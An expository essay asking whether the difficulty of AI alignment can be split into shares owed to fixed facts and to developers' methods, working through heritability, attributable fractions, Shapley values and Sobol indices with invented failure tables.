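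Yes-or-no outcomes raise the same issue. Martin notes in *Gene-Environment Interaction and Twin Studies* that causes of a disease can be additive on the scale of liability, the hidden score behind the disease, but not on the scale of risk. Suppose liability follows a bell curve, and anyone more than three standard deviations above the mean gets the disease. If two causes each raise liability by one standard deviation, either one alone raises the risk from 0.1% to 2.3%, and both together raise it to 15.9%. The same cause therefore adds about 2 percentage points by itself and almost 14 when the other is present.

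Changing the scale can remove some interactions and allow shares to be calculated, but *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990) warns that such a transformation drastically changes the causal model and may hide relationships of practical use. For example, a manager with a fixed budget for hours will want to know that the careful method saves three times as many hours under harsh facts, a difference that disappears on a logarithmic scale. Other interactions remain under any sensible change of scale. When response curves cross, as the plants' curves do, they still cross on any scale that keeps larger outcomes larger.

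Finding an additive scale would not make the shares stable either. Under additivity, the effects of the causes no longer depend on the make-up of the population, but heritability still does, though Lewontin writes that the make-up becomes irrelevant and Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, similarly says that heritability estimates are then no longer merely local. In the gardener's additive example, the tall variety is always 6 centimetres taller and rich soil always adds 4. Genetic differences account for 69% of the variance when both varieties and both soils are equally common. If 90% of each variety grows in rich soil, they account for 86%. If the soils are equally common but 90% of the plants are the tall variety, they account for 45%. Because the effects are additive, the gardener can predict what better soil will do to any plant without knowing these shares.

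### The defence of heritability

Lewontin ended by urging his colleagues to stop "the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". The philosopher Neven Sesardic has been one of his most persistent critics. Oftedal describes four of Sesardic's replies: that a local analysis can still be causal, that results carry over to similar environments, that additivity is not so rare, and that heritability is useful in several kinds of research.

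Oftedal finds the case for local causes convincing and illustrates it with a computer user who moves a cursor by pressing a key. Pressing the key causes the movement, but only because of wiring and software that everyone takes for granted. In this analogy, researchers who estimate heritability are asking about the key, while Lewontin emphasises what would happen if someone changed the wiring.

Bourrat (2019) makes a similar case in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, using a simplified example about skin cancer. There are four genotypes, and only G4 changes the risk. Heritability is zero in a population without G4, because replacing any genotype there with another makes no difference to the risk, but it is above zero in a population where a third of people have G4. Both figures correctly describe the causes of variation in their own population, even though genes affect cancer in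 the same way in both. Bourrat adds that causal claims in many sciences hold only against a certain background, so anyone who dismissed heritability for being local would have to dismiss those claims too.

Egeland also thinks that Lewontin sets too high a standard for causal claims. People know that sugar consumption causes diabetes without having studied it in every environment. They know that an extra copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ without knowing the full mechanism. In his view, a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences cause some of the variation, provided that interaction and covariance are not large.

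These replies refute the claim that heritability contains no causal information, but they do much less for the share question. Egeland concludes that genes probably cause *some* of the variation, whereas the share question asks for a particular fraction. When 90% of attempts use the ordinary method, differences in the facts cause most of the differences in failures, and someone forecasting a typical attempt should ask about the facts first. But the careful method also prevents 70 of the 90 failures under harsh facts, which nobody could work out from the 82%.

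Sesardic's claim about similar environments is right for small changes. If every developer uses the ordinary method, the facts' share is 100%, and if developers are careful in 1% of attempts, it falls only to 98%. Egeland adds that how far heritability estimates generalise is an empirical matter, and that studies have found high heritability for general intelligence in countries with different cultures. Oftedal worries that it is hard to tell whether two complicated environments are similar in the ways that matter. A new alignment method might look like a small change and have a large effect, or the reverse. People who ask the share question also tend to be interested in large changes, such as a decade of additional safety work.

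The most important disagreement is about how large interactions are in practice. Egeland cites reviews finding that many reported interactions between genes and environments fail to replicate. Those that do replicate are usually too small to hide the separate effects of each. If facts and methods in alignment interacted this weakly, an analyst could ignore the interaction and speak of their separate effects. Oftedal objects that Sesardic has no direct evidence that additivity is common in human behaviour, and that experiments on plants and animals have found many traits that are not additive. It is still unknown whether complex human behaviour resembles those traits.

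Failing to detect an interaction is weak evidence that it is absent. *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* compares several simple models and finds that analysis of variance often misses real interactions, because it has much less statistical power to detect them than to detect separate effects. A two-by-two experiment with equal group sizes measures one factor's effect at each level of the other. The difference between those two effects has twice the standard error of their average, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many subjects.

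An interaction can also be large and account for little of the variance. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (2016) argues that interactions between genes can produce mostly additive variance, and that other ways of setting up the calculation attribute a large part of the variance to non-additive effects. The same can happen with facts and methods. In the two-by-two example, the careful method prevents 10 failures under mild facts and 70 under harsh ones. That gap of 60 is the same in every population of developers, yet the interaction accounts for 28% of the variance when 90% of attempts are careful and 6% when 90% are ordinary. An analyst who saw only the 6% figure might drop the interaction as a minor correction.

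None of this shows that interactions in human traits are large. Reported interactions have often failed to replicate, which is a good reason to doubt any particular one until it is confirmed. Lewontin's word "useless" is also too strong, since he allows that variance analysis can help predict how fast selection will change a population. Oftedal thinks heritability can also help cancer researchers choose factors to study further, because they don't need to know what a new policy would achieve. On policy, Oftedal sides with Lewontin and concludes that heritability cannot measure how effective a social programme will be unless additivity has been firmly established.

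### What is fixed is the whole curve

None of these authors was writing about AI, and Carlsmith does not describe his problem profile in terms of response curves. But his examples of facts fixed by nature have that form. One is which training regimes lead to scheming, where the answer is a result for each regime rather than a single number. Another is how much competitiveness developers would lose by keeping an AI agent's reasoning readable to people, a loss they would face only if they chose to do that.

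In each case, nature determines what would happen under every method, and people choose which method to use. In the function Y = f(N, M), the value of N fixes an entire row of the table. If the facts are harsh, developers cannot change how many failures each method gives, 90 for the ordinary method and 20 for the careful one, but they can choose between the methods. It therefore makes no sense to ask what portion of the 90 is fixed, since nature fixes the whole row but does not force anyone to use the ordinary method.

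This also explains how two people can agree that the facts of alignment are fixed and disagree about whether effort is worthwhile. Someone who says the difficulty is fixed may mean only that the curve is not up to us, which is true by definition, or may mean that the curve is flat, so that every method gives about the same number of failures. A flat curve would be a reason to give up on better methods, but the claim that it is flat needs its own evidence. Carlsmith says that in harder problem profiles the problems appear more consistently, in a wider range of systems, and take more effort and resources to resolve. This describes a curve that stays high across many methods and comes down only with considerable effort and resources, so it does not imply that the curve is flat.

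Curves could cross in alignment too, if a strategy such as interpretability worked better than the alternatives on one problem profile and worse on another. Suppose two profiles are equally likely, and half of developers put their effort into interpretability while the other half slow down. The numbers of failures per 100 attempts, again invented, are as follows.

| | Interpretability | Slowing down |
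|---|---|---|
| **Profile A** | 10 | 50 |
| **Profile B** | 50 | 10 |

Both rows and both columns average 30, so the facts and the methods each account for none of the variance, and their interaction accounts for all of it. Yet a developer who knows which profile is true can choose the right method and have 10 failures instead of 50. One who does not know can expect 30 with either method.

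## Can responsibility be split between causes that work together?

Shares of variance describe a whole population of attempts, but someone assigning blame usually has one outcome in mind. Lewontin's example of bricks and mortar suggested that nobody can divide such an outcome between its causes, which here would mean dividing the 90 failures under harsh facts and the ordinary method. Physicists routinely make such divisions, however, and *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 1988) explains what makes their case different.

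### Contributing and making a difference

Sober considers a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law of gravity gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and dividing each force by the particle's mass gives the acceleration that force produces. Suppose gravity produces 3 metres per second squared and electricity produces 1 in the same direction. Gravity then contributes three quarters of the total acceleration, and we can work this out without comparing the particle with any others.

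A cause can contribute most of an effect and still explain none of the variation in it. If a cloud of particles is subject to the same gravity but the particles carry different charges, gravity may contribute most of each particle's acceleration. The differences in acceleration still come entirely from electricity, so an analysis of variance would give gravity a share of zero.

A cause can also produce an event without making a difference to whether it happens. In Sober's story, Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands ready to fire if Holmes doesn't. Holmes's shot killed Moriarty but made no difference to whether he died. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replies that both judgements come from the same subtraction, the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with some alternative in its place. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with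 nobody firing, and none compared with Watson firing. Even if Northcott is right that there is only one concept here, it doesn't divide responsibility into shares. A pupil with no genes would have no exam score, and neither would a pupil with no environment, so by this subtraction genes and environment each account for the entire score.

Sober's biological example is Jane's height. Her genes and her food don't act like the two forces on the particle, because neither produces any height without the other. If bodies instead grew by collecting "height particles", some from the genes and the rest from the environment, we could count how many came from each source. Sober's condition is that contributions need a common currency, which means that each cause must supply some amount of the same thing. Forces meet this condition, and height particles would too, but genes and food do not.

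A cannon also fails the condition. How far the ball flies depends on the amount of powder and the angle of the barrel, but neither contributes a separate number of metres. Suppose the ball flies 500 metres with a small charge and a low angle, 600 with a large charge, 550 with a steeper angle and 650 with both. The effects are additive, since the large charge adds 100 metres at either angle. We can therefore attribute 100 of the 150 extra metres to the larger charge and 50 to the steeper angle. But we can't divide the whole 650 metres this way, because without powder the ball would have stayed in the barrel whatever the angle. Additive effects are therefore not enough to let us divide an outcome between its causes.

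Responsibility can sometimes be split even when causes interact. Suppose bodies grow by collecting height particles, and a rich diet leads Jane's genes to supply 130 of them instead of 100, while another child's genes supply 100 on any diet. The causes interact because the effect of the diet depends on the genes. If Jane's diet also supplies 50 particles directly, she has 180 in total, 130 from her genes and 50 from her diet. Interaction makes it harder to predict what a change would do, but we can still count what each cause supplied.

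### Researcher-hours as a currency

Sober was not writing about AI, but if we apply his condition to alignment, there must be something that the fixed facts and the methods both supply. The most promising candidate is researcher-hours, because people already describe the difficulty of alignment in terms of the effort it would take.

The number of hours a problem takes depends on how people work as well as on the facts. In the earlier example of repair times, harsh facts added 60 hours if developers used the ordinary method and 30 if they used the careful one. So if a problem takes 1,000 hours to solve and the developers put in 600, we can't say that the facts created 1,000 hours of difficulty and the developers removed 600, because the figure of 1,000 already assumes a method. Nobody can calculate the hours due to the facts without first choosing a method, in the way that a physicist can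 calculate the gravitational force on a particle without knowing its charge.

Counting hours also leaves out much of what people choose. An hour spent on the wrong technique counts as much as an hour spent on the right one. Delaying a release may prevent a disaster while using few research hours. In the waiting problem described earlier, doubling the staff doubles the hours without bringing a solution any closer. And we can't convert a shortfall of 400 hours into a number of failures without knowing the function f, which describes how failures respond to effort.

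Some narrower questions in alignment do have a common unit for dividing responsibility. If a training set contains 1,000 wrong labels, and one contractor wrote 700 of them and another wrote 300, a developer can divide the errors by counting them. But this count divides responsibility only between two people. None of the wrong labels came from nature, even though nature determines what a model learns from them.

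### What removing a cause would prevent

Several fields have adopted rules that produce shares without a common currency. Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have happened if a given cause had been absent:

attributable fraction = (cases with the cause − cases without it) ÷ cases with the cause

In the two-by-two example, replacing harsh facts with mild ones while keeping the ordinary method cuts failures from 90 to 20, a reduction of 78%. Replacing the ordinary method with the careful one under harsh facts also cuts failures from 90 to 20. The two reductions add up to 156%.

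Sums like this are normal. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical yearly rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people.

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smokers** | 1 | 3 |
| **Smokers** | 4 | 12 |

If these differences are all causal, people who smoke and drink would have 3 cases instead of 12 without smoking, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. They would have 4 without drinking, so 67% are attributable to alcohol, and the two shares add up to 142%.

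The explanation comes from a model of causation that Rothman proposed in 1976. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Flicking a switch, for example, turns on a light only if there is also power, intact wiring and a working bulb. Most diseases have several sufficient causes. When one of these is complete, the resulting case is attributable to every component in it, because removing any one component would have prevented the case.

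The same model can sort the 90 failures. Assuming that no failure had more than one sufficient cause, they divide as follows.

| What the failure required | Failures |
|---|---|
| Neither harsh facts nor the ordinary method | 10 |
| Harsh facts, with either method | 10 |
| The ordinary method, with either set of facts | 10 |
| Harsh facts and the ordinary method together | 60 |

Changing the method would prevent the 10 failures that required only the ordinary method and the 60 that required both. Changing the facts would prevent the same 60 and a different 10. The two fractions of failures prevented add up to more than 100% because both include the same 60. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe the same pattern in 35 hypothetical cases caused by smoking and asbestos, 21 of which required both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, or 86%, and removing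 asbestos would prevent 25. They give the asbestos figure as 61%, but 25 ÷ 35 is 71%, so their total should be 157%.

People who expect such fractions to add up to 100% draw false conclusions from them. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to people's work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that far less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this reasoning fallacious, because one case can be attributable to many causes and the sum has no upper limit. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives a similar example. The major risk factors for breast cancer had an attributable fraction of about 25%, and people inferred that the other 75% was not attributable to known causes. Likewise, if better methods would prevent 78% of failures,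 it does not follow that the facts are responsible for the remaining 22%.

Rothman and Greenland apply the point to genes with an example from poultry. Certain fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, since only one strain develops it. A farmer who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds white corn will think the trait is due to diet. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet, and that every disease is 100% inherited and 100% environmental in this sense.

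Some statistics avoid overlap by assigning each case to a single cause. The Global Burden of Disease study does this for lost years of healthy life, a practice that grew out of the need to write one cause of death on each patient's record. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* objects that this makes causes look independent. Removing a cause would save exactly the health loss assigned to it only if the causes were independent. An AI incident database that allowed one cause per incident would have the same defect, because the form's designer would decide how the 60 joint failures were assigned.

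The attributable fraction helps predict what one change would achieve on its own, provided the estimates are causal. A developer who wants to know how much the careful method would help can use the 70. The matching figure for the facts is harder to use because nobody can swap harsh facts for mild ones, and because the figure depends on which milder facts the analyst imagines. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with diet, since many healthy diets could replace a poor one and their effects might differ.

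Removal also misses causes that have a substitute, as Holmes's shot did. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses the difference between excess cases, which would not have happened without the cause, and etiologic cases, in which the cause played a part. Suppose the 10 attempts that harsh facts alone would ruin are the same 10 that the ordinary method alone would ruin. Each cause may then play a part in as many as 80 failures, but removing either still prevents only 70. The failure counts in the two-by-two example are the same whether or not these are the same 10 attempts, so we can't tell from the counts whether they are.

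### Dividing by order

Shares stop overlapping if we change the causes one at a time and credit each with whatever its change adds. The changes take us from mild facts and the careful method, which produce 10 failures, to harsh facts and the ordinary method, which produce 90.

| Order of changes | Credited to the facts | Credited to the method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | 10 | 70 | 80 |
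| Method first | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Whichever cause changes first accounts for 10 failures, and the other accounts for 70. The total of 80 excludes the 10 failures that happen even with mild facts and the careful method. The joint failures count toward the cause that changes second, because they appear only once both causes are present.

Epidemiologists have used this rule since the 1990s, usually in the opposite direction, starting with all the causes present and removing them in turn. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define each cause's share as the further fall in disease from removing it after certain others. They show that the shares add up to the same total in every order. In this direction, the first cause removed is assigned all the joint failures, because removing it prevents them.

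The rule suits cases where someone actually plans to act in that order. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* recommends it for health measures that governments introduce one after another. A developer about to add a second safety measure could use the rule to estimate what that measure will achieve beyond the first.

Nobody has such a plan for facts and methods. The order in which causes arise does not settle how to divide their joint effect, so the facts need not be put first just because they existed before any developer chose a method. Putting them first would leave the method with 70 of the 80 failures. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance, and who falls on an icy path many years later and breaks a hip. The injury came long before the ice, but that is no reason to credit it only with the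 falls it would have caused on dry ground.

### The Shapley value

If no order is better than another, one can average each cause's share over all the orders. In the two-by-two example, the facts' share is 10 failures in one order and 70 in the other, which averages to 40, and the method's share also averages to 40. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in *A value for n-person games* (1953). He wanted to put a value on the prospect of having to play a game, so that players could compare it with other prospects, and was not trying to measure causes.

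In Shapley's setting, players form groups, and each group S has a worth v(S). Here the players are the two causes, and the worth of a group is the number of failures it adds to the first 10. Harsh facts alone add 10, the ordinary method alone adds 10, and both together add 80. With n players, the value for player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With two players, each weight is one half.

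Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. Modern accounts usually give four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the worth of every group is the sum of its worths in two separate games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those games.

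The two-by-two example splits into three smaller games, which show how the axioms determine the answer. In the first, harsh facts add 10 failures and the method adds none, so by the dummy and efficiency axioms the facts get all 10. In the second, the ordinary method adds 10 failures and the facts add none, so the method gets all 10. In the third, 60 failures appear only when both causes are present. The two causes are interchangeable, so by symmetry each gets 30. By additivity, each cause gets 10 + 30 = 40 in total. The other rules each violate an axiom. Removal violates efficiency because it assigns 140 failures when there are only 80, and division by order violates symmetry.

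### The case for the Shapley value

The additivity axiom is the hardest to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes game theorists who called it "mathematically convenient" and much less innocent than the other axioms. The case for the Shapley value would be weak if it depended on this axiom.

The Shapley value can be derived without additivity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982) drops both additivity and the dummy axiom and instead requires strong monotonicity, which means that a player's share must not fall if the player comes to add at least as much as before to every group. This is an attractive rule for a workplace, since nobody who becomes more useful in every team should lose pay as a result. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and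 efficient rule that meets this requirement. Basteck and Huettner (2023) reach the same rule by keeping the dummy axiom but replacing additivity with the requirement that no group of players can increase its total payoff by shifting worth between its smaller subgroups or by lowering its own worth.

These results strongly support using the Shapley value to share costs, an application described in Malawski's *Wartość Shapleya*. Suppose two laboratories each need a testing facility. One would pay £6 million to build its own and the other £8 million, but a shared facility costs £10 million. If the first laboratory pays first, it owes £6 million. If it pays second, it owes the £2 million left after the other has paid £8 million. Its share is the average, £4 million, and the other laboratory pays £6 million. The laboratories must divide the whole bill, so efficiency is part of the task, and the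 shares need only follow a rule that both laboratories agree is fair.

However, Young keeps efficiency as an axiom, as do Basteck and Huettner, and efficiency is the doubtful axiom when applied to causes. It requires the shares to add up to the total. The share question leaves open whether the difficulty of alignment can be divided into such shares, so an argument that starts from efficiency assumes that it can. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, make a similar objection in statistics, where analysts use the Shapley value to rank the variables in a model. They see no clear reason to expect the importance of variables to add up, especially when the variables interact.

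Epidemiologists nevertheless find the average useful for summarising many causes at once. Ferguson and colleagues applied it to ten risk factors for ischaemic stroke, using data from 32 countries. Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so they sampled 10,000 at random. They estimated that 88.6% of the strokes would not have occurred if all ten factors had been absent. The estimated average share was 23.0% for high blood pressure, 19.5% for physical inactivity and 1.4% for diabetes. They stress that the accuracy of these figures depends on their assumptions about which factors affect which. Even if the assumptions are right, 23.0% is an average over thousands of orders of removal, so it isn't an estimate of what a campaign against high blood pressure alone would achieve.

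### What an equal split cannot predict

The following invented situations all have the same Shapley shares.

| Situation | Mild, careful | Mild, ordinary | Harsh, careful | Harsh, ordinary | Shapley share of each cause | Failures the careful method prevents under harsh facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-by-two example | 10 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| Additive causes | 10 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
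| Either cause is enough | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 0 |

If an analyst reported only that facts and method account for 40 failures each, the developers could not tell whether switching to the careful method would prevent 70 failures, 40 or none. Kumar and colleagues explain that the Shapley value is an average of several quantities, and the effect of changing one input is only one of them, so the value does not correspond to any particular action. Verdinelli and Wasserman add that the Shapley value has no clear interpretation of its own, whereas leaving a variable out of a model has a definite effect on the model's prediction errors.

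An equal split can also hide large differences between the causes. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. The Shapley value always divides the product equally between them. If one input is 100 and the other is 0.1, the product is 10 and each gets 5. The expected product stays at zero until both inputs are known, so the calculation treats them as equally necessary regardless of their size.

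*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) generalises the problem to methods whose shares add up to the difference from a baseline and which treat each input separately when there is no interaction. SHAP, a popular tool based on the Shapley value, is one of them. For even moderately flexible models, such shares alone cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the model's output would change if its inputs changed. Doing better requires strong extra assumptions about the data or about how the model learns. The theorems are about explaining the outputs of trained models, not about why AI projects fail, but the table above has the same defect on a small scale.

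Shapley shares could also mislead policymakers. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* models eleven barriers that a person must get past in sequence to have an algorithm's decision corrected. The baseline chance of success is 0.0018%. The Shapley shares are fairly even, and the largest, for lack of legal knowledge, is 11.0%. Removing any single barrier achieves almost nothing because the others remain, but a reformer might take the 11.0% to mean that removing this one would solve about a ninth of the problem. In a version where people who pass one barrier are more likely to pass the rest, the best reform of a single group of barriers raised success to 4.5%, while coordinated reform raised it to 96.8%. The study describes its Shapley shares as an allocation under the model, not a causal claim.

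Defenders can reply that the calculation is causal if its inputs are. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses a version of the value in which each group's worth comes from intervening on its members instead of observing them. This is an improvement when the data are full of correlations. But the figures in the two-by-two example already show what each combination would produce, so they don't need this correction. The 40 is an average of two causal effects, 10 and 70, and developers facing harsh facts will only see an effect of 70.

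The shares also depend on how many causes the analyst counts. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant variable to a model changes the shares of the others, even though the model behaves as before. The same can happen in alignment, because "methods" covers many separate choices. Suppose the careful method consists of two checks, the ordinary method omits both, and the analyst counts each omission as a separate cause. If omitting one check does as much harm as omitting both, the facts' share rises from 40 failures to 50 and each omission gets 15. If either check alone gives full protection, the facts' share instead falls to 30 and each omission gets 25. The failures in the two-by-two example are the same in every version.

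Percentages can avoid these problems when they are used only as weights in a ranking. The County Health Rankings in the United States give 40% of the weight to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to medical care and 10% to the physical environment. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* accepts such weights for combining measures into a ranking, as long as users say openly that the weights reflect value judgements. It rejects them as evidence about causes or as a basis for policy. A ranking of AI companies by safety could use weights in the same way.

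An agreed split looks most useful for assigning blame. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether courts could apportion legal responsibility by comparing causes, and finds that calling one cause more important than another can mean several things. If one company supplied a faulty training tool, another skipped its tests, and 60 failures happened only because of both mistakes, charging each company for 30 might be a fair settlement. An equal split makes sense there because both companies could have acted differently and both can pay.

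Splitting responsibility makes less sense between a company and the fixed facts. Nature cannot pay for the 30 failures assigned to it, so the split would only reduce what the company owes. A court would more likely ask what the company could have done, and the careful method would have prevented 70 failures. Whether the company is to blame for all 70 depends on whether it knew of the careful method and could afford it, and none of these rules takes that into account.

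## Variation across what? The missing population

A share of variance describes differences between many cases, so it avoids the problem of dividing a single outcome. But the facts can have a share only if they differ from case to case, and alignment has only one set of fixed facts. The two-by-two example hid this difficulty by making mild and harsh facts equally likely. Nobody can count the worlds with harsh facts the way a geneticist can count the carriers of a gene in a population, so anyone who wants a share must first say which cases it covers.

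### Developers and training runs

The cases we can observe are AI developers or their training runs. Suppose the facts in our world are harsh and half of developers use the careful method. Those developers have 20 failures per 100 attempts and the rest have 90, so the variance is 1,225, all of it due to methods. If the facts are mild, the two groups have 10 and 20 failures, and the variance is 25, again all due to methods. The facts' share of the variance is zero in both worlds, even though the facts determine whether developers average 55 failures or 15.

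Having one head has no heritability for the same reason. Lewontin warned that a variance term may be small only because its cause hardly varies. Every developer faces the same deep facts, so a share of zero would be no evidence that those facts are unimportant, and studying more developers would not help. Real training runs also differ by chance, but accounting for this would only divide the variance between methods and luck, and would still attribute none of it to the facts.

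### Model families and earlier engineering problems

AI models do differ by family, so a researcher could train several families in several ways and calculate how much of the variance in failures is associated with family. That share might help developers decide which family to build. But because developers choose the family, it counts as a method, and comparing families only compares methods within one row of the two-by-two table. Calculating the share attributable to the facts requires comparing one row with the other.

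Earlier engineering problems come closer to being the missing population, because engineers faced different facts when they built aircraft, bridges and nuclear reactors. Suppose a historian studies 100 such problems and finds that half were mild and half harsh, that engineers were careful in half of each, and that the failure rates match the two-by-two example. The facts' share would be 39%. That figure would be the same whether alignment resembled the mild problems or the harsh ones, so we could not use it to work out how much of alignment's difficulty comes from its own facts.

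The share would also depend on which problems the historian included. With 90 mild problems and 10 harsh ones, it would be 50%. There is no agreed list of relevant cases for AI. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* discusses five reference classes, or groups of supposedly comparable cases, into which people have put an AI catastrophe. These classes include the arrival of a new intelligent species, past predictions of human extinction and past forecasts about transformative technologies.

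The historian's list could still help someone choose a starting probability. If 10 of 100 comparable problems had harsh facts, they might start with a 10% chance that alignment does too. The population would then be the possibilities that person considers, and the old engineering problems would only be evidence about how likely each one is.

### Possibilities weighted by credence

Carlsmith already uses such a population when he adds up results over possible problem profiles. He weights each profile by a person's credence in it, which is the probability they assign to it given what they know. The split between methods also becomes a credence, about what developers will do. Someone who gives 50% to harsh facts and 50% to the careful method will get a 39% share for the facts, as before. The arithmetic is the same as in biology, but the variance now describes this person's uncertainty, since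 only one row of the table is true.

Engineers and scientists call this kind of calculation variance-based sensitivity analysis. An analyst starts with a model that has uncertain inputs, gives each input a probability distribution and runs the model on many random combinations. The analyst then divides the variance of the results among the inputs. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

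Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the expected outcome for someone who knows Xᵢ but not the other inputs. In the two-by-two example, the expected outcome is 15 failures under mild facts and 55 under harsh ones. The variance of those two numbers is 400, and 400 ÷ 1,025 is 39%.

*Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes this index as the expected reduction in variance from fixing the input. With the same numbers, learning that the facts are harsh leaves outcomes of 20 and 90, which have a variance of 1,225. Learning that they are mild leaves 10 and 20, which have a variance of 25. The average of the two variances is 625, which is 400 less than the original 1,025. The reduction holds only on average, since learning that the facts are harsh raises the variance from 1,025 to 1,225 and so makes the outcome less certain.

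The total-effect index also includes every interaction that involves the input:

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains that the top of this fraction is the variance we should expect to remain after learning everything except that input. Uncertainty about the facts leaves a variance of 25 if we know that developers use the careful method, and 1,225 if we know that they use the ordinary one. The average is 625, so the facts' total-effect index is 61%. The methods' index is also 61%, and the two add up to 122% because both include the interaction.

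The two indices can differ greatly. In the earlier example, where interpretability suits one problem profile and slowing down suits the other, both first-order indices are zero and both total-effect indices are 100%. Analysts who want to simplify a model therefore rely on the total-effect index. If an input's total-effect index is small, they can safely fix that input at any reasonable constant, according to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024).

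Both indices depend on how uncertain the analyst is about the inputs. *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering* (2014) describes them as measuring the impact of the inputs' uncertainty on the output. The next table shows both indices in the two-by-two example for people with different credences, all of whom expect half of developers to be careful.

| Credence in harsh facts | Expected failures | Total variance | Facts | Methods | Interaction | Facts' total effect |
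|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 289 | 50% | 22% | 28% | 78% |
| 50% | 35 | 1,025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 61% |
| 90% | 51 | 1,249 | 12% | 82% | 6% | 18% |
| 99% | 55 | 1,229 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2% |

When a person's credence in harsh facts rises from 50% to 99%, the facts' share falls from 39% to about 1% and their total-effect index falls from 61% to 2%, even though the facts haven't changed. At that point an analyst could replace the uncertain facts with harsh ones and lose almost nothing. The facts still matter, because replacing them with mild ones would cut the forecast from 55 failures to 15. If researchers proved that the facts are harsh, the facts' share would drop to zero, but the failures they help to cause would stay the same.

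### Sensitivity analyses of AI-risk models

Analyses of this kind are uncommon in work on AI catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that such work usually conveys uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. One recent exception, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research at an ever-increasing rate without extra chips or human researchers. The model is about how fast AI could improve and doesn't directly address how hard alignment is.

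In this model an explosion happens only if two ratios are both greater than 1:

r_E = g_ν ÷ g_R

r_C = k·s·g_h ÷ [(1 − σ)·g_R]

The first ratio is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency means how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The second ratio is the equivalent for the ceiling on research set by tasks only humans can do. The three inputs written with a g are annual growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

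| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency (g_ν) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth in research effort (g_R) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| How quickly long tasks become rare (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| How well research tasks replace one another (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of growth in task length (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Growth in the length of tasks AI can do (g_h) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

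Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of these inputs and scored each one 1 if it produced an explosion and 0 if not. Of these, 49% produced one. Learning the growth in efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the variance in this score, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the others. Adding it to the 45% gives efficiency a total-effect index of 76%.

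The 45% depends on how uncertain the growth rate of efficiency is, so it isn't the portion of an explosion that efficiency causes. In the formulas, research effort matters at least as much. Halving g_R doubles the first ratio, exactly as doubling g_ν does, and it also doubles the second. The index for research effort is only a quarter as large, mainly because the evidence on it is better. The top of its range is 1.8 times the bottom, compared with 4.8 times for efficiency. The range for efficiency is wide because Tadepalli pooled four estimates, which run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. If new data settled efficiency's rate at exactly 0.92, its index would fall to zero, although both ratios would depend on that rate as much as before.

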